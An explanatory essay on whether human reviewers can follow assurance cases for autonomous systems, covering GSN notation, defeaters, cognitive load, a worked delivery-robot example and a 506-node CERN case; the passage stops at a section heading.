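# Human review of assurance cases for autonomous systems: workability and cognitive load

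## What an assurance case is and what its reviewer must do

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Companies in aviation, rail, healthcare and the nuclear industry write such cases to show a regulator, a customer or their own management that a product is fit for service. The practice is more than fifty years old, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

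Autonomous systems, which pursue their goals without direct control by a human operator, have raised the worry that reviewers may no longer be able to follow assurance cases. Some engineers and researchers expect the cases to become too large for any human to review. Others think good structure will keep them readable, and still others think reviews go wrong for reasons that have little to do with size. This disagreement is hard to assess without a fairly concrete idea of what a reviewer does.

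Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) contrasts assurance cases with guidelines such as DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical airliner software but gives no explicit rationale for why meeting them is enough. The developer who writes an assurance case has to supply that rationale, which opens the reasoning to criticism and gives the reviewer one more thing to check.

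### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is whatever the developer offers to support a claim, such as a test report, an analysis or an inspection record. An argument step connects evidence to a claim, or several lower claims to a higher one, and gives the reason the evidence or lower claims are sufficient.

That reason can fail even when every lower claim is true. In one of Rushby's examples, a system meets a 10-millisecond limit because its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, given some assumptions about the mechanism that binds them. But nobody can show that an aeroplane is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are safe. Both arguments go from the components to the whole, and in a diagram they would look much the same.

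An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support. Real cases contain many assumptions. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, distinguishes deductive arguments, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, where they only make it probable. Assurance arguments are mostly inductive, so there is nearly always room for a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or the step that links them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose developer claims that it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

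A reviewer can attack the conclusion or the reasoning. Rebuttal means producing grounds for the opposite claim, say an incident report about a failure that supposedly never happened. Undercutting leaves the premises alone and breaks the inference. In the example from SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, from which it seems to follow that the driver is breaking the speed limit, until someone adds that the road is private. (Elsewhere the same standard uses "undercutting" more loosely, for any additional facts that challenge the argument, and it acknowledges the inconsistency.)

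Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most widely used way to draw an assurance case as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s. The shape of each node in the diagram shows its type. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which describes the argument step between a goal and the goals beneath it. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to evidence. Ovals marked A or J hold assumptions or justifications, and another shape holds context, such as the conditions of use. Lines with solid arrowheads run down from a claim to its support, and lines with hollow arrowheads lead to context, assumptions and justifications.

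The main alternative to GSN is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard. Its arrows point upwards, from the support to the claim, but Rushby considers the difference in emphasis more important. CAE emphasises the justification of each argument step, which may take a good deal of text, while GSN emphasises the overall shape of the argument and allows the author to leave out a strategy that seems obvious. Rushby warns that different readers may then silently fill the gap with different reasons. Assurance 2.0, a stricter development of CAE, makes this reasoning more explicit. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that an argument step usually carries a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the lower claims establish the higher one.

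### A delivery robot that must stop

Suppose a company wants to use a small robot to carry parcels along pavements. The robot's full safety case would cover many hazards and might run to hundreds of pages. The invented fragment below covers one hazard in ten nodes.

| Node | Kind | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Claim | The robot stops before it touches a pedestrian | Top of the fragment |
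| C1 | Context | Town-centre pavements, by day, dry or wet, at up to 6 km/h | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue over the parts of a stop: detecting, deciding, braking | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | Nobody steps into the robot's path less than 2 metres ahead of it | S1 |
| G2 | Claim | The robot detects every pedestrian in its path | S1 |
| G3 | Claim | The robot commands a stop within 0.3 seconds of detecting a pedestrian | S1 |
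| G4 | Claim | The robot comes to rest within 1 metre of the command | S1 |
| Sn1 | Evidence | Detection results on recorded street footage | G2 |
| Sn2 | Evidence | Timing logs from bench tests | G3 |
| Sn3 | Evidence | Brake test report | G4 |

In CAE the content would be the same, but S1 would become an argument node with prose explaining why a stop consists only of detecting, deciding and braking. In Assurance 2.0 the argument would also need a side-claim, perhaps that the distances the robot covers during the three parts add up to less than 2 metres. The GSN version contains no such statement, so the reviewer has to think of it.

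### Four stages of review

In 2007 Tim Kelly, whose doctoral work at York did much to shape GSN, proposed a four-stage review that the SCSC standard keeps. The stages are ordered by necessity and difficulty. A reviewer who gets stuck at one stage may have little reason to go on, since an argument can look weak at the end only because its author expressed it badly.

The reviewer begins by identifying the argument's main claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. For the robot, this means keeping in mind the top claim, its setting and the plan of dividing a stop into parts. It also means noticing that the claim is narrow, since a robot that stops perfectly and then blocks a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement would satisfy G1. This stage takes little effort with a decent diagram. Without one, reviewers have to reconstruct the argument from the documents, which the standard calls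 "industrial archaeology", and they can spend whole rounds of comments on presentation before reaching the content.

The reviewer next checks the form of the case, looking for claims that depend on themselves, claims with nothing under them, evidence with no evident role, and fragments that connect to nothing. For this, the reviewer needs to see only a node and its neighbours, keep some record of which nodes are done, and have almost no knowledge of robots. Software can perform some of these checks. The robot's case passes all of them.

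In the third stage, the reviewer checks whether the author has said enough for a reader to understand the argument fully. The robot's case has a gap here, because G2 puts no time limit on detection and the clock in G3 starts only after detection. A robot that took two seconds to notice a pedestrian would satisfy both claims and still run into someone. To find the gap, the reviewer has to read G2 and G3 together, with G1 in mind, and look for something missing from all three. Suppose the developer then amends G2 so that detection takes at most 0.1 seconds.

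The reviewer tries to defeat the argument only after this. The standard suggests several lines of attack, including coverage (whether the evidence covers everything the conclusion claims), dependency (whether apparently separate evidence shares a common flaw), relevance and robustness. A good first step is to check the arithmetic. At 6 km/h the robot covers about 1.7 metres a second, so it travels about 0.7 metres during the two delays, which total 0.4 seconds. Braking adds 1 metre, and the total of 1.7 metres is within the 2 metres of A1, though without much to spare.

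But the context includes wet pavements, and G4 gives a single braking distance, so the reviewer has to open the brake test report. This is part of auditing the evidence, a fifth step that the standard places after Kelly's four, in which the reviewer checks that the evidence exists, is trustworthy and supports the claim. Suppose the report covers only dry paving. If water halves the grip, the braking distance doubles to 2 metres and the total stopping distance rises to about 2.7 metres. A1 allows a person to step out 2 metres ahead, and the robot would hit them. Each of the ten nodes looks reasonable by itself, and the flaw appears when the reviewer considers the context, the assumption, three claims and a detail from the test report together.

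A1 can also be challenged, since children do run out from behind parked vans. A reviewer would have to think of this from their own knowledge of streets, because nothing in the case would prompt it. The SCSC standard describes searching for what the author has left out as one of the most difficult parts of the work, because the search has no natural end. In theory, a determined critic can always find another way to undercut an inductive step, so the reviewer also has to judge when to stop.

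The developer might answer the wet-paving defeater by limiting the robot to 4 km/h in the rain, which brings the total down to about 1.3 metres. Whoever reviews the next version needs to know why that limit is there, or they may well agree to remove it. Gohar and colleagues drew on 46 papers to set out what a record of a defeater should contain. They conclude that current practice preserves this sort of history poorly, with developers tracking defeaters inconsistently and often leaving the rationale implicit.

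### Who the reviewers are

The developer's own staff usually review the case first. The SCSC standard recommends reviewers who have stayed somewhat independent of the writing, or who can at least put themselves in the position of the person who must accept the case. It adds that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince. An independent assessor may then examine the case, and a certification authority, regulator or customer decides whether to accept it. Early in a project, the best the developer can often hope for from these outsiders is what the standard calls a "non-negative" response, meaning that they see no serious flaw so far.

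Outside reviewers nearly always know less about the system than the authors do. The authors designed it or work with the people who did, while the reviewers have the documents and perhaps some meetings. Authors skip steps that seem obvious to them and use the project's own terms and acronyms. The robot's engineers might all know that "detects" means the camera has picked out a person in two successive frames. A reviewer would have to realise that the word needed explaining, and then ask.

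Reviewers from outside the project are also presumably less prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, than people who have spent years making the system work. Rushby treats this bias as a central problem in evaluating assurance cases, so it isn't clear that the people who know the system best should do the whole review.

### Working memory and cognitive load

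Everything a reviewer compares at once has to fit in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, gave the best-known estimate of its size, about seven chunks, where a chunk is anything a person can treat as a single unit. People can hold more by recoding several items into one chunk. Miller suspected that the recurring sevens were only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed many kinds of experiment and estimated the limit at about four chunks when people cannot rehearse or regroup the material.

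The capacity of working memory is still not settled. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compared a task that tends to give figures near four with one that tends to give six or more. It concluded that both tasks draw on the same capacity, and that in the first task one unit goes to the operation the person is carrying out. If this holds for reviewing, carrying out a check uses some of the capacity the reviewer also needs to hold the facts being checked.

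The limit applies to how much a person can relate mentally at once, so it does not imply a maximum number of nodes. The experiments also used material such as coloured squares, whereas a reviewer has paper, a diagram and a calculator. Still, even the robot's small case comes close to the limit. The stopping-distance calculation needs a speed, two delays, a braking distance and the 2 metres of A1, and the reviewer must think of doing it before writing any of it down.

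Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on this limited store. The theory comes from research on teaching. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* (Kirschner, Sweller and colleagues, 2018) divides the load of new material into two parts that add together. Intrinsic load comes from the subject, particularly from how many of its elements a person must consider together. Learning fifty French words in an hour is hard, but the intrinsic load is low because one can learn *chat* without thinking about *chien*. Writing a few correct sentences with the same words involves fewer elements but a higher load, because gender, number and verb endings affect one another.

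By the same reasoning, a case that deals with 500 independent hazards one at a time could be long and tedious without being especially complex. The robot's case has only ten nodes, but it already contains half a dozen elements that depend on one another. Length and intrinsic load are separate quantities, and anyone arguing about whether reviewers can cope has to say which one they expect to grow.

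Extraneous load comes from the presentation. If an assurance case scatters the robot's ten nodes over four documents, gives the speed in metres per second in one and kilometres per hour in another, and calls the robot both "the platform" and "the unit", the review becomes much harder although the engineering is the same. A better layout or notation can remove this load, but it cannot remove difficulty in the engineering itself, such as the fact that braking distance depends on the weather.

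Expertise reduces intrinsic load. The narrow limits on working memory that Kirschner and colleagues describe apply to new information, whereas material that a person has already organised in long-term memory is recalled as one chunk. A brake engineer sees speed, delay and grip as one familiar quantity, stopping distance, and has working memory left to question A1. A reviewer new to the subject has to hold each piece separately. The knowledge gap between authors and reviewers therefore leaves reviewers with less spare working memory as well as less information. The theory should be applied to reviewers with some caution, since it grew out of studies of students, who mostly want to absorb what they read, while reviewers are supposed to challenge it.

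### What would count as workable

Whether human review is workable can mean at least four things: whether reviewers finish in the time available, whether they find the serious flaws, whether competent reviewers working separately reach the same verdict, and whether they can explain it. For the robot, the serious flaw is the wet pavement, which matters much more than an unlabelled arrow.

A process can pass some of these tests and fail others. Reviewers who checked only the form of the robot's case would finish within an hour, agree almost perfectly and approve a machine that cannot stop in the rain. Thorough reviewers might find the braking flaw but disagree about A1, because one thinks 2 metres is a fair assumption for a wide, quiet pavement and another is thinking of a particular school gate. The company's permission to operate would then depend on which reviewer was assigned. If both could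 explain their reasons, a third person could at least investigate the point they disagreed on.

Explanation also matters after the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for a "sentencing statement" that justifies deployment, and they require the case to identify every defeater that remains at that point as a residual risk. For the robot, the statement would have to give reasons for accepting 2 metres that the regulator could still defend after a collision.

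## The case that autonomous systems will overload reviewers

The delivery robot's ten nodes covered only one hazard, at little more than walking pace, yet a reviewer could still misjudge them in many ways. A driverless car presents many more hazards, in more varied places, with less time to recover from a mistake. People who worry about human review expect the assurance cases for such systems to become too difficult for even a conscientious reviewer to judge properly.

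### Where the claim comes from

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US nonprofit that does research for the government, published a series of papers on assuring autonomous systems between 2016 and 2021. David Tate wrote or co-wrote all the ones discussed here. These papers make most of the points needed to argue that autonomous systems will overload reviewers, but they don't make that claim themselves.

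The early concern was testing. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) argued that testing adaptive autonomous systems comprehensively is impractical or impossible. They proposed licensing a system much as states license drivers, for particular missions in particular conditions, based on an argument from the available evidence. They noted that engineers had historically assembled these arguments by hand.

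Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a set of slides on test and evaluation, wrote that assurance cases had traditionally relied on things such as exhaustive testing, designed experiments and a trained human operator. Tate argued that autonomy "breaks this model" because testers don't know all the factors that matter and can't assume that a system behaves smoothly between the points they test. Tate (2020), in *T&E of Cognitive EW*, concluded that cognitive electronic warfare systems need "more sophisticated arguments" than mere automation does.

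In the IDA paper *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) wrote that as systems have become more complex, people's ability to follow their logic "has eroded", and that machine learning does away with procedural logic altogether. But they were writing about the systems, and their point doesn't necessarily apply to assurance cases. A reviewer can reasonably accept a component whose inner workings nobody can follow if the tests and the safeguards around it are good enough.

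Tate's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021) contrasts self-driving cars with toasters and telephones, for which separate specialists can look after safety, security and reliability. In a self-driving car these are too closely linked for that, and the resulting "highly interconnected assurance cases can be complex". Tate adds that, fortunately, there are software tools for developing and managing them. Tate concludes that engineers are able to build assured, trustworthy autonomous systems, but doesn't discuss how much of a complex assurance case a reviewer can follow.

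The IDA researchers reasoned from the properties of the systems and did not observe anyone reviewing a case. Official guidance has since moved a little closer to the overload claim, though on no better evidence. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends assurance cases and lists thirteen testing challenges they help with. It also warns that cases for complex autonomous systems "can become intricate and challenging to manage", can take a lot of time and resources, and can make overall confidence hard to assess. Managing a case is different from judging one, although intricacy presumably makes both harder.

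So the overload claim goes a step further than these sources do. In a strong form it has four premises:

1. Autonomy gives an assurance case more to establish, so the case grows.
2. Many of the additions depend on one another, so a reviewer must consider more things together.
3. The system and its surroundings keep changing, so reviewers must keep repeating the work.
4. Reviewers' time and working memory do not grow to match.

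If all four hold, there should be some level of complexity beyond which reviewers approve cases that they haven't really judged.

### More for the case to establish

Autonomous systems often work in places that their designers can't fully describe. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three US workshops about this problem, concluded that such environments have no clear boundaries, may change abruptly and may include adversaries, which makes every part of assurance harder, from specifying behaviour to certifying it. The delivery robot's context, C1, is one line about town-centre pavements by day. A fuller version would have to cover street markets, roadworks, dogs on long leads and teenagers who block the robot's way for fun.

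Testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for much of routine safety, as Haugh and colleagues point out, so when the operator is removed, the assurance case also has to cover the decisions operators used to make. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) gives the example of not crashing into trees. A system might hit a tree because it didn't see it, didn't recognise it as a tree, didn't understand that trees are impassable, planned a bad path, or chose the tree over something worse. Testers need to tell these causes apart, since a system that avoids trees for the right reasons is more likely to avoid them in situations that nobody tested. A case that follows this advice needs evidence about all five.

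Learned components also change the kind of claim a developer can make. G2 states that the robot detects every pedestrian in its path. A detector trained on examples is very unlikely to achieve this, so the developer has to claim a rate instead. Suppose the detector misses none of 3,000 pedestrians in tests. If those encounters were independent and typical of real use, a reviewer could be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, a robot with 200 people in its path each day would still miss one every five days on average. In place of G2, the case therefore has to establish at least five things: what the miss rate is, how many people the robot meets, what happens after a miss (perhaps involving a soft bumper), that the test encounters were independent, and that they were typical. The last two may both be false if the 3,000 people were filmed on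 four streets in June.

A case needs further claims when people work alongside the system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), where BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, gives probably the fullest picture of what a case for an AI system would contain. It includes an example from intensive care, where nurses sometimes have to give an urgent drug before a doctor has written the prescription. An AI system that required an electronic prescription could prevent them from doing this, so the case has to include claims about how the ward really works.

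The BIG argument is a template in GSN. It has an ethics argument at the top, supported by one or more arguments about the safety of whole systems. Each system argument rests on one or more arguments about AI models, which may be single-purpose, such as a model that spots pedestrians, or general-purpose, like those behind chatbots. A company that ran both pavement robots and delivery drones, each with three learned models, would need one ethics argument, two system arguments and six model arguments. Some links in the template also point to a separate confidence argument, which might justify, for example, the belief that the developer has identified every hazardous scenario.

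The ethics argument would be unfamiliar to many safety reviewers. It covers benefit, harm, human autonomy, transparency and justice. The main justice claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and the constraints on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. A supporting claim is that no group has an unacceptable combination of roles, such as bearing risk without getting any benefit. For the delivery robot, reviewers would have to consider pedestrians who never order parcels, which a brake engineer has no special qualification to do.

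More than one authority may also have to approve the system. Tate mentions separate certification for safety, cybersecurity, effectiveness and reliability, each of which could have its own standards and criteria for sufficient evidence.

These arguments are fairly convincing about the range of subjects a case must cover, but less so about its size. Habli and colleagues expect the detail in a case to depend on how critical, novel and uncertain the system and its context are, so a slow pavement robot might need only a much less detailed version of their template. Good design can also reduce the work a case requires. Habli and colleagues describe a drone whose monitor stops the AI component from sending sudden large changes of direction to the propellers, so the developer may have to show less about the component itself. Greater autonomy does not always make a case more difficult, either. Tate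 asserts that a system that works with people in real time needs a more sophisticated case than a fully autonomous one.

The published sizes of assurance cases don't show whether autonomous systems will overload reviewers. One air traffic control case reportedly runs to more than 500 pages and cites about 400 documents, but air traffic control depends heavily on human controllers. Any overload from that case would be a problem that predates autonomy, and if reviewers coped with it, length alone is less of a concern. A case for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead and leaves nearly everything else to the driver, reportedly has 317 nodes. Scaling up that number to estimate the size of a driverless-car case would be unreliable, because there seems to be no published node count for a complete case to check the estimate against. Node counts also depend on the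 author, since one engineer may put into a paragraph what another spreads over six nodes.

### How far the additions depend on one another

Length alone doesn't make a review complex, so the argument that autonomous systems will overload reviewers depends heavily on its second premise, that autonomy adds claims reviewers can't judge separately.

Habli and colleagues, for example, describe a robot that helps people with limited mobility dress at home. It has to monitor someone who is partly undressed, and a remote support team can check on the system. The monitoring helps keep the person safe but also intrudes on their privacy, so a reviewer can't settle the privacy claim without knowing how much monitoring the safety claim requires.

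Another example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. Tate and colleagues describe a scenario in which strong wind pushes the drone off its path and also makes its estimates of its own speed less accurate, which matters most near trees and buildings. They suggest licensing it first for light winds over flat ground, then for either stronger winds or obstacles but not both, and only later for the two together. If one reviewer approved the evidence on wind and another approved the evidence on obstacles, both could be right and the drone could still crash when flying near obstacles in strong wind.

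It is much less clear how common such interactions are. Both examples come from researchers illustrating a method, who would naturally pick situations where it was useful. Engineers also try to design interactions out, and the drone's monitor is one such attempt. But Tate warns that monitors interact with the functions they watch, which adds complexity and calls for more testing. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that a monitor for an image classifier usually has no correct answer to compare the classifier's output with while the system is running.

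Developers also have to choose between writing one case and several. Tate asserts, explicitly "without proof", that separate cases for safety, security and reliability would take more work than a unified case for overall dependability, because the same features of an autonomous system cause problems for all three. But a unified case would give reviewers a very large amount of material. If the cases stay separate, checking how safety and security interact may not be part of any reviewer's job.

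Rushby (2014), in *Mechanized Support for Assurance Case Argumentation*, distinguishes two purposes of an assurance case, reasoning and communication, and holds that for reasoning the argument should approach the standards of mathematical proof. A developer who writes down the interactions, stating every dependency, gets closer to that standard but also gives people more to read.

### Reviewing the same case again

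An assurance argument is useful only in the context its author intended, so Topcu and colleagues conclude that assurance is not "once and for all". They want the argument to adapt continually as the context changes, in a way that everyone concerned can see. Habli and colleagues similarly describe the safety case as changing with new evidence about how the system performs in use. Tate and colleagues suspect that the test phase may never end for systems that keep learning after release.

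They also describe a "double effort" when requirements change during development. Engineers must change the system, and then someone must license it again, possibly with different limits on its use. The delivery robot shows why relicensing can be awkward. Suppose an update makes its detector more accurate but slower, raising the detection time from 0.1 to 0.35 seconds, and the developer amends the time limit in G2 to match. The evidence on detection is now better, but the robot travels about 1.1 metres during the two delays. With 1 metre of braking, it needs nearly 2.1 metres to stop on dry paving, which is more than the 2 metres assumed in A1.

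Most updates will leave most of a case untouched, so the third premise doesn't imply that reviewers must start over each time. Tate and colleagues think that a strong theory of how to combine evidence from different parts of a system would reduce the rework. Until reviewers have one, they need another way to tell how far the effects of a change reach, which again depends on the interactions. Someone who looked only at the detector would probably have welcomed this update.

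### The arithmetic of a large case

Engineers wrote an assurance case with 506 nodes for the equipment that protects CERN's particle accelerator. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each node of a case that size, a single pass would take about 84 hours, or a little over two working weeks. The ten minutes is an assumption, since a line of context might take a few seconds and a test report could take a day. The air traffic control case cites 400 documents. Reading them at an hour each would take ten working weeks, probably far longer than reading the case's own 500 pages.

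Reading time alone does not make human review unworkable. Even twelve complete readings a year, one for each monthly update, would take about 1,000 hours, roughly half of one person's working year. That is substantial, but organisations routinely pay for work on this scale.

The number of possible combinations of nodes is more worrying than the reading time. A case with *n* nodes has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 506 nodes form 127,765 pairs. Checking each pair for one minute would take more than 2,100 hours, about a working year. Doubling the number of nodes doubles the reading time but roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

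| Case | Nodes | Hours at ten minutes a node | Lines in the diagram | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, one hazard | 10 | 1.7 | 9 | 45 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 317 | 53 | 316 | 50,086 |
| Worked example | 506 | 84 | 505 | 127,765 |
| Twice the worked example | 1,012 | 169 | 1,011 | 511,566 |

The table assumes that each node except the top one connects to only one node above it. Real diagrams sometimes have more connections.

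A reviewer could need to compare at most 127,765 pairs, and the real number is surely far lower, because the two items in most pairs are unrelated. The brake test report, for example, has no bearing on the claim that the company trains its telephone staff. The diagram's lines join only 505 pairs, about 0.4% of the total. But a reviewer who checked only those would miss the wet-pavement flaw, because no line joins the context of wet pavements to the braking claim.

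The useful figure is somewhere in between, and it depends on how many other nodes each node affects. If each node affects five others, the 506-node case has 1,265 pairs to consider, which would take about 21 hours at a minute each. If each affects 20, there are 5,060 pairs, which take as long to compare as the whole case takes to read. Both workloads are manageable, and they grow in proportion to the number of nodes, unlike the total number of pairs. The overload claim would succeed on these grounds only if autonomy greatly increased the number of dependencies per node, and none of the researchers quoted here has measured that.

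The calculation assumes that reviewers know which pairs to consider, which makes their task look easier than it is. It also leaves out flaws that involve more than two nodes, such as the wet-pavement flaw, which reviewers could not have found by comparing any single pair.

### Notes, diagrams and colleagues

Reviewers write things down, draw on the diagram, keep lists of open questions and ask colleagues instead of working from memory. Auditors don't hold a large company's accounts in mind either, and nobody concludes that auditing one exceeds human cognition. This is a good answer to anyone who argues that the size of working memory directly limits the size of a reviewable case.

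Notes help less with noticing that two facts are connected. To find the robot's flaw, the reviewer has to have wet pavements in mind while reading about brakes, perhaps a hundred pages and three days later, and with limited memory they can still miss the connection. Experience helps, since a brake engineer would probably ask about rain without prompting. But Topcu and colleagues suggest that arguably no academic programme offers the mix of disciplines that autonomous systems require, so a single reviewer is unlikely to have such instincts about all of brakes, machine learning, hospital wards and distributive justice.

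A team can supply the missing expertise and time. Five people could read the 506 nodes in about 17 hours each. Dividing the nodes at random, however, would split about four-fifths of the possible pairs between reviewers. Modules are meant to keep related material together, but the obvious division for the robot still gives the braking claim to a mechanical engineer and the street conditions to someone who knows about pedestrians. The engineer might approve a competent set of tests on dry paving, and the colleague might approve a realistic description of a town centre in the rain. They would then find the mismatch only if one of them mentioned the dry paving or the rain to the other, though neither detail had seemed like a problem.

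## The case that large assurance cases can be kept reviewable

The two colleagues who missed the wet paving were reviewing a case in which the street conditions never appeared next to the braking claim. Many safety engineers would blame the way the case was written more than its size. They hold that an explicit argument makes a reviewer's work easier, because without one the reviewer has to work out from scattered documents that braking depends on the weather.

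In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. One described a project whose safety documentation was hard to navigate, with evidence "spread out over hundreds of pages of documents". The assurance case then tied each piece of evidence to an argument.

A large case should therefore be compared with reviewing the same system without one. The air traffic control case cites about 400 documents, but most of them would presumably exist anyway, so the ten weeks of reading may not be a burden the case adds. A reviewer with no case might have to read more of them just to find out which ones mattered.

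A written argument also lets the reviewer trace any claim to its evidence. SCSC recommends explicit references for this, and a short report that summarises the argument and directs readers to the full material. Someone who doubts that the delivery robot stops within a metre can go directly to the brake test report. Written arguments make objections easier to state, too. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) quotes an assessor at a US certifying agency who said that cases let regulators be "less ambiguous and more focused on what the problem is".

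Specialists can share the work of review if the case has a clear structure. The SCSC guidance suggests splitting a case where responsibility for the system is split, as long as someone manages the relationships between the parts. Whether such modules lower the load is a separate question.

Review can also begin while the case is small. Seven of the nine people Cheng and colleagues interviewed advised starting the case early in development and updating it with the system. A reviewer who has already accepted the plan for the robot's stopping argument has less to take in when the test reports arrive. But a reviewer who follows a project for two years becomes a bit of an insider and may stop noticing the team's assumptions.

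### Arguing by eliminating doubts

The fullest public example of a large case uses eliminative argumentation, a method that John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Its authors state a claim, list the reasons it might be false, and gain confidence in it as they deal with each one. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, distinguish defeaters that rebut a claim, undermine evidence or undercut an inference. Applied to the robot, the method would go roughly like this:

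1. The author writes the claim that the robot comes to rest within 1 metre of the command.
2. The author rebuts it: "unless the pavement is wet".
3. The author answers with evidence, such as a brake test on wet paving.
4. The author undermines that evidence: "but the test robot had new tyres".
5. The author writes an inference rule, which says why the answers are enough. Here it might be that a robot which stops in time on dry and wet paving will do so everywhere it is allowed to go.
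6. The author undercuts the rule: "unless there are wet leaves".

The author continues until each branch ends in evidence that needs no further challenge or in an unresolved doubt. The author marks any doubt accepted without further argument as "residual", so the reviewer can see what risk the developer proposes to tolerate.

The method also suits step-by-step review. In one of Diemert and colleagues' examples, the doubt is that a sorting routine has a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together justify moderate confidence that it has none, and under an inference rule written in advance, a formal proof would raise that confidence to high. Once the proof is available, the reviewer can concentrate on the proof and the rule.

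All this moves some of the hardest work, the search for defeaters, from the reviewer to the author, who may still miss a defeater such as rain. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search depends on who is doing it, suffers from confirmation bias and can become superficial.

### The machine protection system at CERN

CERN's Large Hadron Collider sends two particle beams around a 27-kilometre tunnel. One beam stores as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam can wreck the machine. The machine protection system has 400 microseconds to detect a problem and divert the beams into a large graphite block.

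Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, describe how four people wrote an assurance case for this system. Three were engineers at Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian consultancy that specialises in such cases, and the fourth was a doctoral student. They worked from public documents, namely eight papers and four technical reports. After two weeks of collecting and studying these, they spent about seven weeks writing, with each person responsible for one of the four main subsystems. Five more engineers reviewed the result over two weeks, and then three senior CERN experts examined it. The case has 506 nodes, which the consultancy's engineers consider medium-sized. (An earlier report on the project, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, in *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, counts 509.)

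One claim is that the interlock, which relays warnings, takes less than 100 microseconds to signal the dumping system to act. The team put four defeaters beneath this claim, one for each way they could foresee the signal being blocked or delayed. The first is that damage to the signal loop might interfere with it. The answer is that a damaged line carries no signal, and the dumping system dumps the beam when it receives no signal. A reviewer can click the evidence node to open the CERN document that describes this design.

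The team wrote 105 defeaters and sorted them by how well the public documents dealt with each one. The CERN experts then reviewed the list and reclassified 27.

| How the documents dealt with the doubt | Team's count | After CERN's review |
|---|---|---|
| Described it and its remedy precisely | 13 | 23 |
| Described it, but the remedy was not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
| Addressed the risk without spelling it out | 24 | 14 |
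| Did not explore it | 6 | 3 |
| Left the risk without a remedy | 9 | 7 |
| Doubt not relevant | 3 | 1 |

The ten doubts left in the fourth and fifth rows are the study's main evidence that writing the case was useful. The CERN experts confirmed that all ten were relevant and that the public documents did not detail them. Viger and colleagues count these doubts but do not describe each one, although the full case is public. Millet and colleagues had earlier made the stronger claim that ten defeaters "expose unmitigated risks". The later wording is safer, because CERN may have dealt with a risk, or knowingly accepted it, in unpublished documents.

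Viger and colleagues also calculate that the team found 102 of the 108 relevant doubts, or 94%. The six misses were two doubts that the team had dismissed as irrelevant, three claims that the CERN experts turned into defeaters, and one entirely new defeater, about the beam monitors processing the beam's energy incorrectly. The 108 includes only doubts that somebody thought of, so the 94% can't explain why three experts read a 506-node argument and added only one new doubt. The case may have been nearly complete, or the experts may have been too busy following it to think of what was missing.

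### How many connections the team found

The overload argument depends heavily on how often parts of a case affect one another. In a rare count from the CERN project, Viger and colleagues report six places where one of the case's four branches relied on another. The team met twice a week for about two hours, partly to look for such places.

One of the six links addresses a problem like the robot's wet-pavement flaw. The engineer responsible for the dumping system could show that its absorbers withstand a beam of normal density, but the dumping system doesn't control the density. The team recorded this as a defeater and resolved it by linking to the monitoring branch, which covers how the machine checks the beam. All six links lay beneath defeaters, four of them directly. The method seems to have helped here by turning a doubt that one specialist couldn't resolve into a question for the others.

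Six connections between branches is encouragingly few for a case with 506 nodes, but that count excludes connections inside each branch and any that the team missed. The accelerator's designers had also divided the work among the subsystems long before anyone wrote the case.

If the team kept to its schedule for all seven weeks, each regular participant also spent about 28 hours in the meetings. Dividing the case four ways among specialists therefore saved less time than it might seem, but the specialists could use the meetings to compare notes on topics such as absorbers and beam density.

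Some of the reviewers' difficulty came from wording rather than engineering. Early drafts used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same transfer of information, and reviewers couldn't tell whether the differences meant anything. The team agreed on one set of terms and rewrote the case. Good presentation can remove this kind of extraneous load, which arose even though the writers were experienced and trying to write clearly.

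### What CERN's engineers made of it

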